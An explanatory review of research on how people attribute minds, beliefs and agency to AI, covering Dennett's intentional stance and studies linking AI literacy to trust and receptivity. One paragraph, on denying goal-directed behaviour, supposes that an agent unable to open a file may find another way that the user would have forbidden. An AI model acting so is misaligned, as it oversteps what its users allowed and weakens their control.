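Chen and colleagues ran a second study with 604 people in August 2025 to see whether the videos also changed what people did. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction, such as a claim that diving was possible followed by a claim that the area had banned it.

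The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but it barely affected how much people relied on Theta. People gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video, differences small enough to be due to chance. The one exception was that viewers of the machine video responded more strongly to answers that contradicted themselves. Their agreement with Theta fell from 87% for consistent answers to 57% for inconsistent ones, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% across all groups. Thinking of the AI as a machine may have made them read more critically. The questions were trivia with nothing at stake, so people who ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or a broken friendship might respond differently.

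### Separating autonomy from sentience

People might expect a companion both to act for itself and to feel, so the videos cannot show which expectation matters more. Pauketat and colleagues separated the two expectations using an invented "smart artificial assistant" called Corion that does calculations and searches for information.

In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion acted independently and could turn itself on at any time. In one example, when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, Corion switched itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing maths. Others read that Corion could not turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. In the second experiment, which described sentience, Corion either felt intense pleasure at the same cool breeze or felt nothing. In the third and fourth, Corion was described as autonomous, sentient,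 both or neither. In each experiment, participants then read about a working day on which Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated Corion's autonomy at 75 after reading that it was autonomous and 12 after reading that it was not. The equivalent ratings for sentience were 69 and 6. Participants also inferred each quality from the other. This may be because the two concepts overlap, as people in a pilot study considered free will part of both.

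Describing Corion as sentient increased perceived mind more than describing it as autonomous did. Compared with the opposite descriptions, sentience raised the ratings by 2.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary between people) and autonomy raised them by 1.5. This comparison favours sentience, because the questions about mind included whether Corion had feelings, which participants had already read in the sentience description. Averaged over everything the researchers measured, the gap was smaller, with 0.9 for sentience and 0.7 for autonomy.

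The results for threat were less consistent. Participants rated how harmful robots and AI in general might be, and how strongly they supported bans on some advanced AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: autonomy | 254 | Autonomy raised it | None |
| 2: sentience | 256 | Sentience raised it | Sentience raised it |
| 3: both | 741 | Only autonomy raised it | Sentience lowered it |
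| 4: both | 1,451 | Only autonomy raised it | None |

In the second experiment, people read about sentience without any information about autonomy, and sentience made AI seem more threatening. When people also knew whether Corion was autonomous, sentience made no difference to perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers in the second experiment were worried because they assumed a sentient machine would also be autonomous. An unplanned analysis of the fourth experiment supports this idea. The result stayed the same when the researchers removed the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the text.

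Autonomy had a consistent but small effect on perceived harm. In the largest experiment, it accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's answers, and it never changed their support for bans. In that experiment, the researchers excluded 114 people from the group that read about a Corion with neither quality because they failed an attention check, compared with 52 from the other three groups together, so the people who remained in that group may have differed from the rest. This is a smaller worry because the third experiment had no such imbalance and produced similar results for perceived mind and harm.

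### How many people think AI is conscious

Corion was fictional, and the researchers told participants what it could do. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming instead asked 300 US adults about ChatGPT. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that two-thirds of them thought tools like it were conscious to some degree and could have experiences such as feelings and memories.

The two-thirds figure includes people who allowed only some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of Americans are convinced. In a later study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). On a scale like this, someone who answers 10 leans strongly towards no but has not ruled consciousness out.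 The low emotional ratings in Chen and colleagues' studies are therefore compatible with the two-thirds figure. Many people seem unwilling to say that a chatbot certainly feels nothing, even though few seem to think that it feels much.

Colombatto and colleagues also asked about twenty specific mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and guilt. The two sets correspond roughly to perceived agency and perceived experience.

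More recent figures do not show a steady rise in these beliefs. Chen and colleagues asked different groups of people ten of the same questions in November 2024 and August 2025. Average ratings for emotional capacities barely changed (2.14 to 2.19 out of 7), while those for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, perhaps because people had become more familiar with chatbots' mistakes. The researchers also screened the two groups differently, asking the first how much they knew about AI and the second how often they used it, so the groups may not be fully comparable.

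Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that heavier users of chatbots in the 2024 survey attributed more consciousness to them. This counts against the idea that chatbots seem less conscious as people become familiar with them. But the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether long conversations make a chatbot seem conscious or whether people who already find it companionable talk to it more.

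Using an AI can also lower people's ratings of its cognitive abilities. In Chen and colleagues' second study, some participants rated the mental capacities of language models before working through Theta's answers and others afterwards. Among viewers of the companion video, those who had already worked through the answers gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41 compared with 5.83), and the difference was similar among viewers of the tool video. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, which may have made language models seem less intelligent. People's experiences with a system may matter more than how often they use it.

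### Belief or a way of talking

Someone who rates ChatGPT at 30 out of 100 for consciousness may not have a settled belief about it. According to Live Science, the researchers noted that non-experts understand "phenomenal consciousness", the scientific term for having subjective experiences, differently from psychologists and neuroscientists. Some respondents may have meant only that ChatGPT responds sensibly to what they type. Ordinary language also makes mental terms hard to avoid. Freire and colleagues point out that a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" treats the program as a speaker, and that the alternatives are clumsy.

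People's answers are more consistent than we would expect if they were only speaking loosely. In the 2024 survey, those who thought ChatGPT more conscious also attributed to it more of the mental states that usually go with conscious experience. Viewers of the companion video likewise extended what they had heard to capacities the video had not mentioned. People could still be pretending, since readers of a novel can also draw consistent conclusions about a character who does not exist.

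Direct questions can suggest ideas to people, so some researchers study the wording of people's explanations instead. A person might explain a delivery robot's left turn by saying "its wheel was stuck", which gives a mechanical cause, or "it thought the path was blocked", which gives the robot a reason. The second explanation attributes a belief to the robot, even though nobody asked whether robots have beliefs. *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (De Graaf and Malle, 2019) compares explanations of robots' behaviour with explanations of people's and, as its title suggests, treats the wording as evidence that people infer mental states in robots. This method cannot fully settle the dispute, because people could talk about robots as they talk about humans out of habit, without believing that robots have mental states.

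People may also think differently about AI during a conversation than when a researcher questions them afterwards. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. The participants kept diaries for two weeks, shared transcripts of their chats and gave interviews. They had nuanced mental models of AI, but its personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to discourage them from remembering that they were talking to a machine. If so, there may be no single answer to whether they "really" believed it had a mind. The sample was small and mostly young, and it included only people who already used AI in this way.

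### Are people still polite to computers?

Reeves and Nass avoided the problem of belief by looking at behaviour. Their participants rated a computer more highly when they entered the ratings on that same computer, but denied having been polite to it. Nobody repeated the experiment directly for almost thirty years. Heyselaar (2023) did so in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, with 132 participants from a Dutch university and the original instructions. "CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".

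The replication did not find the effect. In the study published in 1994, people who gave their evaluation on the same computer had an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for those who used a different one. In the replication, both groups averaged 5.7. Ratings in the original study also varied less on the same computer, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The replication did not find this difference either. It had more than six times as many people as the original comparison, so it should have detected an effect as large as the original one.

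Heyselaar thinks people respond socially to technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly used them to write documents and email, so a computer that taught them facts and praised itself was a novelty. Heyselaar's other evidence includes a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time.

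Novelty explains some other results less well. Heyselaar says the effect failed to appear in experiments with a text chatbot in 2003 and with robots in 2021 because the technology was no longer new. But most people in 2021 had probably never spent time with a robot. Unless researchers measure how new a technology seems to their participants, they can use novelty to explain almost any result after the fact.

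Heyselaar also offers an explanation consistent with the original theory. People today are used to devices that share information through the internet, so participants in the replication may have assumed that the first computer would have access to what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. The scores fit this explanation well, since both groups gave ratings about as high as those of the polite group in the original study. But Dutch students in 2022 may also have been more generous than Stanford students in the 1990s for unrelated reasons. An experiment that told participants whether the computers were connected could help to decide between these explanations.

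The theory also rests on effects other than politeness. *Talking body* summarises some of them, such as people preferring computers that flattered them and thinking better of a computer labelled a teammate. Heyselaar agrees that these experiments also need direct replications.

Other researchers accept the failed replication but doubt that it applies to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that chatbots are still an emerging technology and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer displaying plain text. This is reasonable, but the replication did not test it.

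*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised version of the theory, in which people gradually learn separate rules for machines through long experience, rather than mindlessly applying the rules they use with other people, as in the original. Under this version, someone who types "please" to a chatbot might be following a habit learned from chatbots, perhaps because polite requests seemed to get better answers, without treating it as a person.

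## When calling a machine an agent is a mistake

A pedestrian who says that a driverless car "saw me and decided to wait" is describing the car as an agent. Daniel Dennett, who introduced the term "intentional stance", proposed a standard, based on prediction, for when such a description is correct. Looking inside the car for a belief or a decision won't help much, because nobody agrees on what either would look like there.

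### Dennett's test

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. She could take what he called the physical stance and trace every electrical event through the machine, but this is possible only in principle. She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that it worked as designed, but the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. She could still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain goals, such as checkmate, and certain information about the board, and then working out the most rational move.

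Dennett thinks we are justified in treating a machine as if it had beliefs and goals when this works and no other method is manageable. He calls this the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer will make the same predictions whether she calls what it has "beliefs" or "information". She doesn't have to think that the computer is conscious or has moral standing, and if it breaks down, she can switch to the physical stance and reason about its hardware.

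Saying that an object has beliefs adds nothing if it only helps us predict what we already knew. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagines someone who claims that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The claim correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we knew that without assuming it had beliefs.

A thermostat is harder to rule out. "It wants the room to be warmer" helps people who do not know how thermostats work, but an engineer can manage without it. This suggests that whether something has beliefs depends on how clever the observer is. Dennett replies with a story about Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, including exactly how his fingers will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares. But unless they also see him as wanting to buy shares, they miss that many other movements,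 or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter test, under which we should explain a system's behaviour by a goal only if no single mechanism explains all of it. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to different sights and smells, and probably no single mechanism connects all of this behaviour. The goal does, so we learn something new by describing it. A simple thermostat would fail the test because one mechanism explains everything it does.

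### Will the car stop?

Suppose a pedestrian reaches a crossing as a robotaxi approaches. Neither she nor an engineer standing beside her could calculate what its software will do. Dennett's method is to work out what the car ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The car has a clear view of the crossing, so it should believe that someone is there. Its purpose is to carry passengers without hitting anyone, so it should stop.

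A pedestrian who thinks a self-driving car "sees" her can use that idea to predict things she has never watched a car do. If she steps back, the car will probably move on, and if it cannot stop in time, it may steer around her. She can also predict some failures, since the car cannot "see" someone behind a parked van. But the idea adds nothing when the car is waiting at a red light, because it would have stopped anyway.

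The description is least reliable when the car has a clear view but its software misinterprets what is there. Under Dennett's method, we assume that anything with a good view of something relevant will normally know about it. This works for people, but a car's software learned from examples how to classify what its sensors detect, and it might misclassify a person in a bulky costume whom any human driver would recognise. A pedestrian who thinks "It sees me" may also expect the car to understand a wave that means "you go first". Nor can she use the intentional stance to predict a failure caused by mud on a sensor, because Dennett says that only the physical stance predicts malfunctions. The best evidence that the car has detected her is that it slows down.

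People readily explain cars in terms of goals. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 Americans short videos of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car did. In one video, it turned right and stopped for two pedestrians. Even when the researchers asked only for a description, 38% of the answers contained words suggesting a purpose. The most common was a form of "wait to", which people can say of a machine without thinking it has a mind.

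Another 382 people then rated the explanations. They preferred those that mentioned the car's goals or intentions, and this preference was equally strong whether the writer had believed the car was driving itself or a human was driving. Dennett's test depends on whether such explanations help people predict what a car will do. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test this, so the explanations people preferred may not be useful.

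### Five different errors

Critics who say that people "anthropomorphise" machines may mean any of five errors, and a person can make one without making the others.

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, as many respondents in the Searchlight poll did, is wrong about how it works but has not mistaken it for an agent. This error may do little harm while the system works well. Dennett notes that most people can predict what a computer will do without knowing what physical principles make it reliable. The error matters more when the system fails, because someone who imagines a database will not expect a chatbot to invent a reference.

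Experts' vocabulary can contribute to this error. Freire and colleagues discuss Mills and Angell's objection that the word "hallucination" suggests a chatbot perceives reality and sometimes loses touch with it. Mills and Angell prefer "AI mirage" because the user, not the chatbot, experiences the illusion.

**Attributing feelings or understanding without grounds.** Dennett's test doesn't establish that anything has feelings. A player who moves from "the computer wants to win" to "it will be upset if it loses" needs separate evidence, and for current systems there is little. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 1% for the chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 70% for the chance that it would exist in 2100. Someone who is sure that today's chatbots suffer might be right, but has poor reasons for being sure.

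It is a mistake to assume that a machine that does one task well can also do others, as a person usually can. Dennett's chess computer could only play chess, so he called its rationality "pinched and artificial." Some of the Indian health workers made this mistake about the diagnosis app. It is easier to make with a chatbot, which can do so many things that its users may not notice its limits.

**Calling a machine an agent can lead people to overlook the people and companies behind it.** "The car decided to wait" leaves out the company that chose how cautiously its cars should drive. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after a crash, a company could talk about what its car "wanted" to draw attention away from the designers. But people can talk about an agent's decisions without forgetting who employs it. For example, a passenger can say that a bus driver decided to skip a stop and still complain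 to the bus company.

**Denying goal-directed behaviour where it exists.** Someone who calls an AI agent "just autocomplete" may understand roughly how its language model was trained and still predict its behaviour badly. Current agents can work for hours on a task such as repairing a large program. The user sets the goal, and the system chooses which files to read, what to try and what to do when an attempt fails. If it cannot open a file, a user who thinks of it as a script will expect it to stop, while one who thinks of it as pursuing a goal will expect it to look for another way, possibly one the user would have forbidden. As people hand over longer tasks, they leave more of these choices to the system, so this error becomes easier to make and more harmful.

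### Do language models have beliefs?

Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake to say that a language model believes or intends something. *AI and World Models* (2026) holds that it is, stating that a language model contains "no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence" and that the intentional stance leads people to assume it has mental states like their own. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) accepts the stance as a harmless shortcut for thermostats, but argues that chatbots' output is sophisticated enough to keep people attributing minds to them long after this has stopped being merely convenient.

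One argument for this side is a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, which Freire and colleagues summarise. A very intelligent octopus listens to messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of them. It can keep up small talk, but it fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words to circumstances it has never observed. Bender and Koller conclude that text alone does not give a system access to meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. It grants that people can still learn true things from a model's output.

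By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They look for internal states that represent the world and for stable tendencies to act, neither of which requires the models to feel anything. They argue that the models meet key requirements of several philosophical theories of representation.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested something close to Dennett's standard on nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 separate questions. Some were about probabilities, such as how likely a patient was to have the disease. Others called for a decision, such as whether to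 order a test or accept a bet.

If a model has something like a belief about the patient, a single number should explain all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder called this number z. It runs from 0 (certain that the patient is healthy) to 1 (certain that the patient is ill). For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

log odds of "yes" = a + b × log odds of z

The log odds of a probability p are log [p / (1 − p)]. The researchers estimated a and b separately for each question and required b to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. In an invented example where a is 4.16 and b is 3, a model orders the test 8% of the time when z is 0.1, 50% when z is 0.2, and 95% when z is 0.4.

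The researchers then estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Weaker models also often required more certainty to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, while the strongest models mostly required the same certainty for both. Nobody could have made these predictions by tracing a model's learned values, so "it believes the patient is probably ill" passes Dennett's test here.

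The same model can hold different beliefs in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the models' answers to a given case depended on the reasoning they had just produced. "ChatGPT thinks I'm ill" could therefore be true in one conversation and false in the next.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have real beliefs. Their experiment covered only single decisions, and many of the questions specified what the model should aim for, so it is better evidence about beliefs than about the goals an agent pursues over a long task.

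Much of this dispute is about what should count as a belief. *AI and World Models* looks for something inside the model, while Dennett judges an attribution of belief only by how well it predicts behaviour. By his standard, the claim that capable models have no beliefs is too strong. But the warning about users does not depend on that claim. A description that correctly predicts a model's medical decisions may still mislead a lonely person who takes the model's kind words as a sign that it cares.

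### Tool or coworker

People who work with AI professionally do not agree either. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 44 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 interviewed in both years. They also used a computer to sort 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million tweets into topics, based on which words appeared in similar contexts. One topic in the news articles included the words "lifelike", "humanlike" and "boyfriend".

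The researchers identified three main debates about AI, including whether it is a tool or more like a coworker. A participant they call Sergio called the coworker idea "more a marketing ploy" and said AI was still a tool. Raymond would not call a chatbot an entity but was willing to call it an "early proto-entity". Mark, who worked for a startup that specialised in emotional AI, thought chatbots were "garbage" unless they had empathy or some other way to understand emotions. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, thought even very advanced systems would probably have no subjective point of view or overarching goal.

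Expertise evidently does not settle the question, though some of these people may have been answering different questions. Ryan was talking partly about inner experience, and Sergio about the role AI plays at work. Anthis and colleagues observe that people tend to place AI on a single line from tool to coworker, even though researchers have proposed frameworks that separate how much the machine does on its own from how involved the user is. A coding agent is hard to place on that line because it chooses its own means, as a coworker would, but works towards a goal that someone else has set.

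These interviews are not evidence about the lay public. The participants had worked in AI for nine years on average, and the researchers recruited them through LinkedIn from people who had signed up for AI events. The sample does not represent AI professionals as a whole either. The articles and tweets show which subjects people wrote about, but not how many of them see AI as having a mind. The interviews ended in 2023, so participants who called AI a tool had not yet seen today's agents work through long tasks on their own.

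## How knowledge of AI relates to openness and trust

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more eager to use it. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) questioned 301 people on the survey site Prolific. Of these, 64% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and 17% predicted that they would want to use it less. Business students and users of LinkedIn and X made similar predictions. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a major European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

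In most of the seven studies, people who scored lower on tests of AI literacy were more willing to use AI, or more "receptive" to it, in the researchers' term.

### What the tests asked

Tully and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests. They wrote 47 questions for the first and kept 25 after data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT criticised the rest. One question is about what training data is for. For the second test, they had two chatbots write a question on each of the 17 skills in a published list of AI literacy skills. In one of these, people have to pick which of four things does not use AI, and the correct answer is a basic calculator.

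Neither test has a question on how a chatbot produces a reply, which most respondents in the Searchlight poll got wrong. Several questions in the longer test are barely about AI, such as those on a security standard for payment cards and on where not to store passwords. In the shorter test, it is wrong to say that AI systems "are programmed using data" and right to say that they "are programmed by computer code", so someone who understands machine learning could lose a mark.

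People lose marks for answering that AI typically excels at human strengths like emotional understanding, moral reasoning or creativity. Those who believe this might well be more willing to let AI do tasks that require these strengths, so low scores could go with willingness even if ignorance played no part. But Tully and colleagues still found the link when they analysed the more technical questions separately, so the questions about human strengths can't fully explain it.

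### How strong the link was

Five of the studies compared individuals' test scores directly with their willingness to use AI. The correlations below are derived from the test statistics in the paper.

| Participants | What they reported | Average test score | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | 17.0 out of 25 | −0.23 |
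| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | 12.5 out of 17 | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults, matched to the population | Preference for AI over a human for five tasks | 13.2 out of 25 | −0.32 |
| 1,000 Prolific users | General openness to AI products | 12.6 out of 17 | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human for 26 tasks | 18.5 out of 25 | −0.19 |

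All five correlations are negative, but they vary widely in size. Among the 1,006 US adults, test scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in willingness, and ten more correct answers went with a shift of about one point towards the human on a seven-point scale. Test scores accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in general openness to AI products.

"Lower literacy" also meant different things in different samples. Someone guessing at random would get about 4 of the 17 questions right, or 7 or 8 of the 25. In most of the studies, even a fairly low scorer (one standard deviation below the average) got more than half the questions right. The exception was the sample of 1,006 US adults, where the link was strongest. There, such a person got 8 or 9 out of 25, little better than guessing. All the participants were students or people who answer surveys online, so the results are weak evidence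 about the many adults who have never used a chatbot.

None of the studies changed what people knew about AI, so they can't show whether teaching someone about it would make that person less willing to use it. Testing that would require experiments that teach people about AI.

### Comparing countries

The link also appeared between countries. Tully and colleagues compared a late-2021 survey of 19,504 online adults by the polling firm Ipsos with an index of AI "talent" from Tortoise Media, a news organisation. They measured willingness by how many people in each country agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. Across the 27 countries in both datasets, agreement was about 6 percentage points lower for each doubling of the talent score.

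Richer countries tend to have more AI specialists, and people there may be warier of AI for other reasons. When the researchers adjusted for the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, the difference fell from about 6 points to about 4. It also remained when they adjusted for economic and population growth.

The talent index counts things like AI job titles, programming activity and online courses, so it measures how many specialists a country has. People who answered the Ipsos survey in countries with more specialists may have known no more about AI than those who answered it elsewhere. With only 27 countries, the analysis also cannot adjust for everything else that differs between them, such as what people associate with AI.

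For *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, of whom 79% said they would accept AI decisions. The researchers call this "AI authority", meaning that people let AI influence what they do without adequate evidence of what it can do. They saw it in four attitudes: faith in AI, forgiveness of its mistakes, gratitude for it, and self-blame when it failed. Someone who thinks a wrong answer was her own fault has no reason to trust the system less next time. In a country where many people see AI as a sign of progress, they may be open to it for reasons that have little to do with how much they know about it.

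People can also treat AI as an authority without seeing it as an agent. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, studied how people judged scientific information from a chatbot. Many relied on a "machine heuristic", assuming that AI output is correct. Some people would trust a pocket calculator in the same way because it has no opinions or motives.

### Magic and awe

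Tully and colleagues propose a different reason for the appeal of AI, and illustrate it with an AI that predicts whether people will find a joke funny. The task seems to need a sense of humour. Someone who knows little about AI can't see how a machine could do it without one, so its success seems magical. This inspires awe, which makes the person want to use the AI. Someone who knows more realises that a program can find patterns in jokes that made people laugh before, without having a sense of humour, so its success doesn't seem magical to them.

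Weizenbaum made a similar claim about ELIZA. Tully and colleagues tested their claim by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People who scored lower on knowledge of AI agreed more, and those who agreed more were more willing to use AI. Among the 1,000 Prolific users, low scorers also reported more awe, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I have goosebumps and gasp".

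It is less clear how much of the link this explains. Among the 1,006 US adults, preference for AI was 0.10 points lower for each extra correct answer, and perceived magic accounted for only an estimated 0.01 to 0.03 points of that difference. In the Prolific study, magic and awe together accounted for roughly the whole link, but the link there was tiny. The effect could also run the other way, since people who already enjoy using AI may be more inclined to call it magical.

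In an extra experiment, the researchers tried to change how magical AI seemed. They had 1,032 US adults read a text describing AI-generated music as either "enchanting and magical" or "practical and efficient", and then say how likely they were to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. People who read the magical description were no more willing to use AI than the others. The link between test scores and willingness was slightly stronger among them, as the theory predicts, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

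The researchers also say that people with low AI literacy are more likely to believe that AI has human qualities, but they asked participants about wizardry and goosebumps, not about qualities such as a sense of humour. A person can find a machine astonishing without thinking it has a mind, as many people do with a jet engine. The results are therefore weak evidence that knowing little about AI makes people see it as an agent.

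### When the link reversed

If seeing AI as magical helps explain the link between knowledge of AI and openness to it, the link should be weaker for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities. Tully and colleagues found this pattern among the online workers who rated 26 tasks, and tested it more directly in their last study, with 1,006 members of a consumer panel. They wrote ten pairs of tasks. One task in each pair seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotions or culture, while the other needed only qualities that people think humans and AI share, such as logic.

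| Field | Seems to need human qualities | Needs only shared qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Creating a fusion dish that represents a culture | Scaling up a recipe to serve 75 to 100 people |
| News | Writing an opinionated editorial | Checking facts and sources |
| Health care | Counselling dying patients | Analysing test results |

Each participant rated only one kind of task. For the human-seeming tasks, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale for each extra correct answer, which is the usual pattern. For the other tasks, it was 0.08 points higher per correct answer.

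The theory of magic predicts that the link between knowledge of AI and openness to it will disappear for ordinary tasks, but it does not explain why the link would reverse. Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know more about AI also think it more capable, and that this makes them more open to it when it does not seem magical.

Careless answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random will score badly on a test and choose answers from across the scale. Attentive people probably prefer a human to counsel the dying, so random clickers will look unusually open to AI for that task. If attentive people lean towards AI for scaling up a recipe, the same clickers will look unusually reluctant to use it there. Tully and colleagues screened out inattentive people, and their result for students stayed the same when they excluded the 42% who had failed an attention check.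 Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but some of the checks were easy (one asked for 12 minus 4), so some careless people probably passed.

*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026), a reanalysis of the study of past use, gives another reason to take this possibility seriously. Inouzhe Valdes separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool (image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps). For each of these four, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used one. He estimated how likely people were to have never used a tool, after adjusting for age, income and several other differences.

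| Chance of never having used the tool | Very low test score | Very high test score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 27% | 35% |
| The other four kinds | 50% | 82% |

"Very low" and "very high" here mean two standard deviations below and above the average. The difference for writing assistants was small enough to be due to chance, although it became clearer when Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same characteristics as the original study. He concludes that people with lower scores had tried more kinds of AI product, but had not necessarily used AI more intensively. He may be right, but when most people have never used a product, anyone who picks survey answers at random will appear to use it a lot.

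### Willing to use it, but not impressed

Low scorers were more willing to use AI, yet they viewed it less favorably. In the study of 1,000 Prolific users, they rated AI as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or piloting a plane, and they were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. The capability result is less certain, because a follow-up survey of 203 people found no difference between low and high scorers. In another follow-up survey, of 202 people, low scorers thought it less ethical to have AI do the 26 tasks from the earlier study.

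Willingness to use AI can therefore differ from trust in it. Someone might ask an AI for a birthday song because it would be amazing if a machine could write one, yet doubt that the song will be any good. An accountant might trust an AI to check a spreadsheet but not want it to write a wedding speech. The four statements about AI products mix willingness and trust, because one of them is about trusting companies that use AI as much as other companies. Across the 27 countries, agreement with that statement by itself was also lower where there was more AI talent.

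Other researchers who tested people's knowledge have found that people who know more tend to trust AI less. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked US adults how far they trusted chatbots for health information. Among the 116 who had seen only the usual short warning that AI can make mistakes, those who knew least about language models trusted chatbots most and were the most confident that they could tell when to rely on one. However, the knowledge test had just two questions, and the researchers had not planned this analysis as a main test.

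Klein-Avraham and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*, gave 800 internet users in Israel a much fuller test, with 26 questions covering several kinds of knowledge. Two kinds were each linked to lower trust in generative AI: knowledge about AI and society, and "epistemic" knowledge, which broadly concerns how we can know whether a claim is sound.

The kind of knowledge tested may help explain why high scorers in one study can call AI capable while those in another distrust it. Knowing what neural networks are may leave someone impressed by what AI can do, whereas knowing how its errors arise and whom they affect gives reasons for caution. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) similarly found that people who better understood AI ethics thought various uses of AI less acceptable. The questions about AI also differed between studies. Zhou and colleagues' measure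 of trust included whether people would act on health advice from a chatbot, which requires more confidence in AI than agreeing that it could compose a song.

### People who say they know about AI

By contrast, surveys that ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI usually find that those who rate it higher trust AI more, often much more. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a study of 934 people, found that trust rose steeply with self-rated AI knowledge (a standardised coefficient of 0.69, where 0 means no link) and less steeply with how often people used AI (0.31).

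In medical surveys too, people who think they know more about AI tend to be more open to it. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 77% of patients who called themselves AI experts were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 49% of all patients. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* reports on a survey of 475 people in the UK, most of whom had or had once had cancer. With each step up in self-rated understanding of AI in cancer care, the odds of being comfortable with AI-assisted diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high.

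These findings contradict those of Tully and colleagues only if people who say they know about AI actually do, and there is little evidence of that. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies in which the same people rated their own AI knowledge and took a test. The average correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.055, indistinguishable from zero. By comparison, one of the tests correlated at 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so other questionnaires might match test scores more closely. In a separate study of 288 teachers, which Verí also reviews, correlations between various self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24.

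The items in *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) show why self-rated and tested knowledge can differ so much. Teachers rated their agreement with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". The test gave them classroom problems, such as choosing the right "temperature" (a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are) for a task.

Self-ratings of AI knowledge probably also measure confidence, familiarity and liking for AI, all of which could be correlated with trust. People who tend to agree with questionnaire statements will also rate both their knowledge and their trust highly. This may explain much of the strong link in China.

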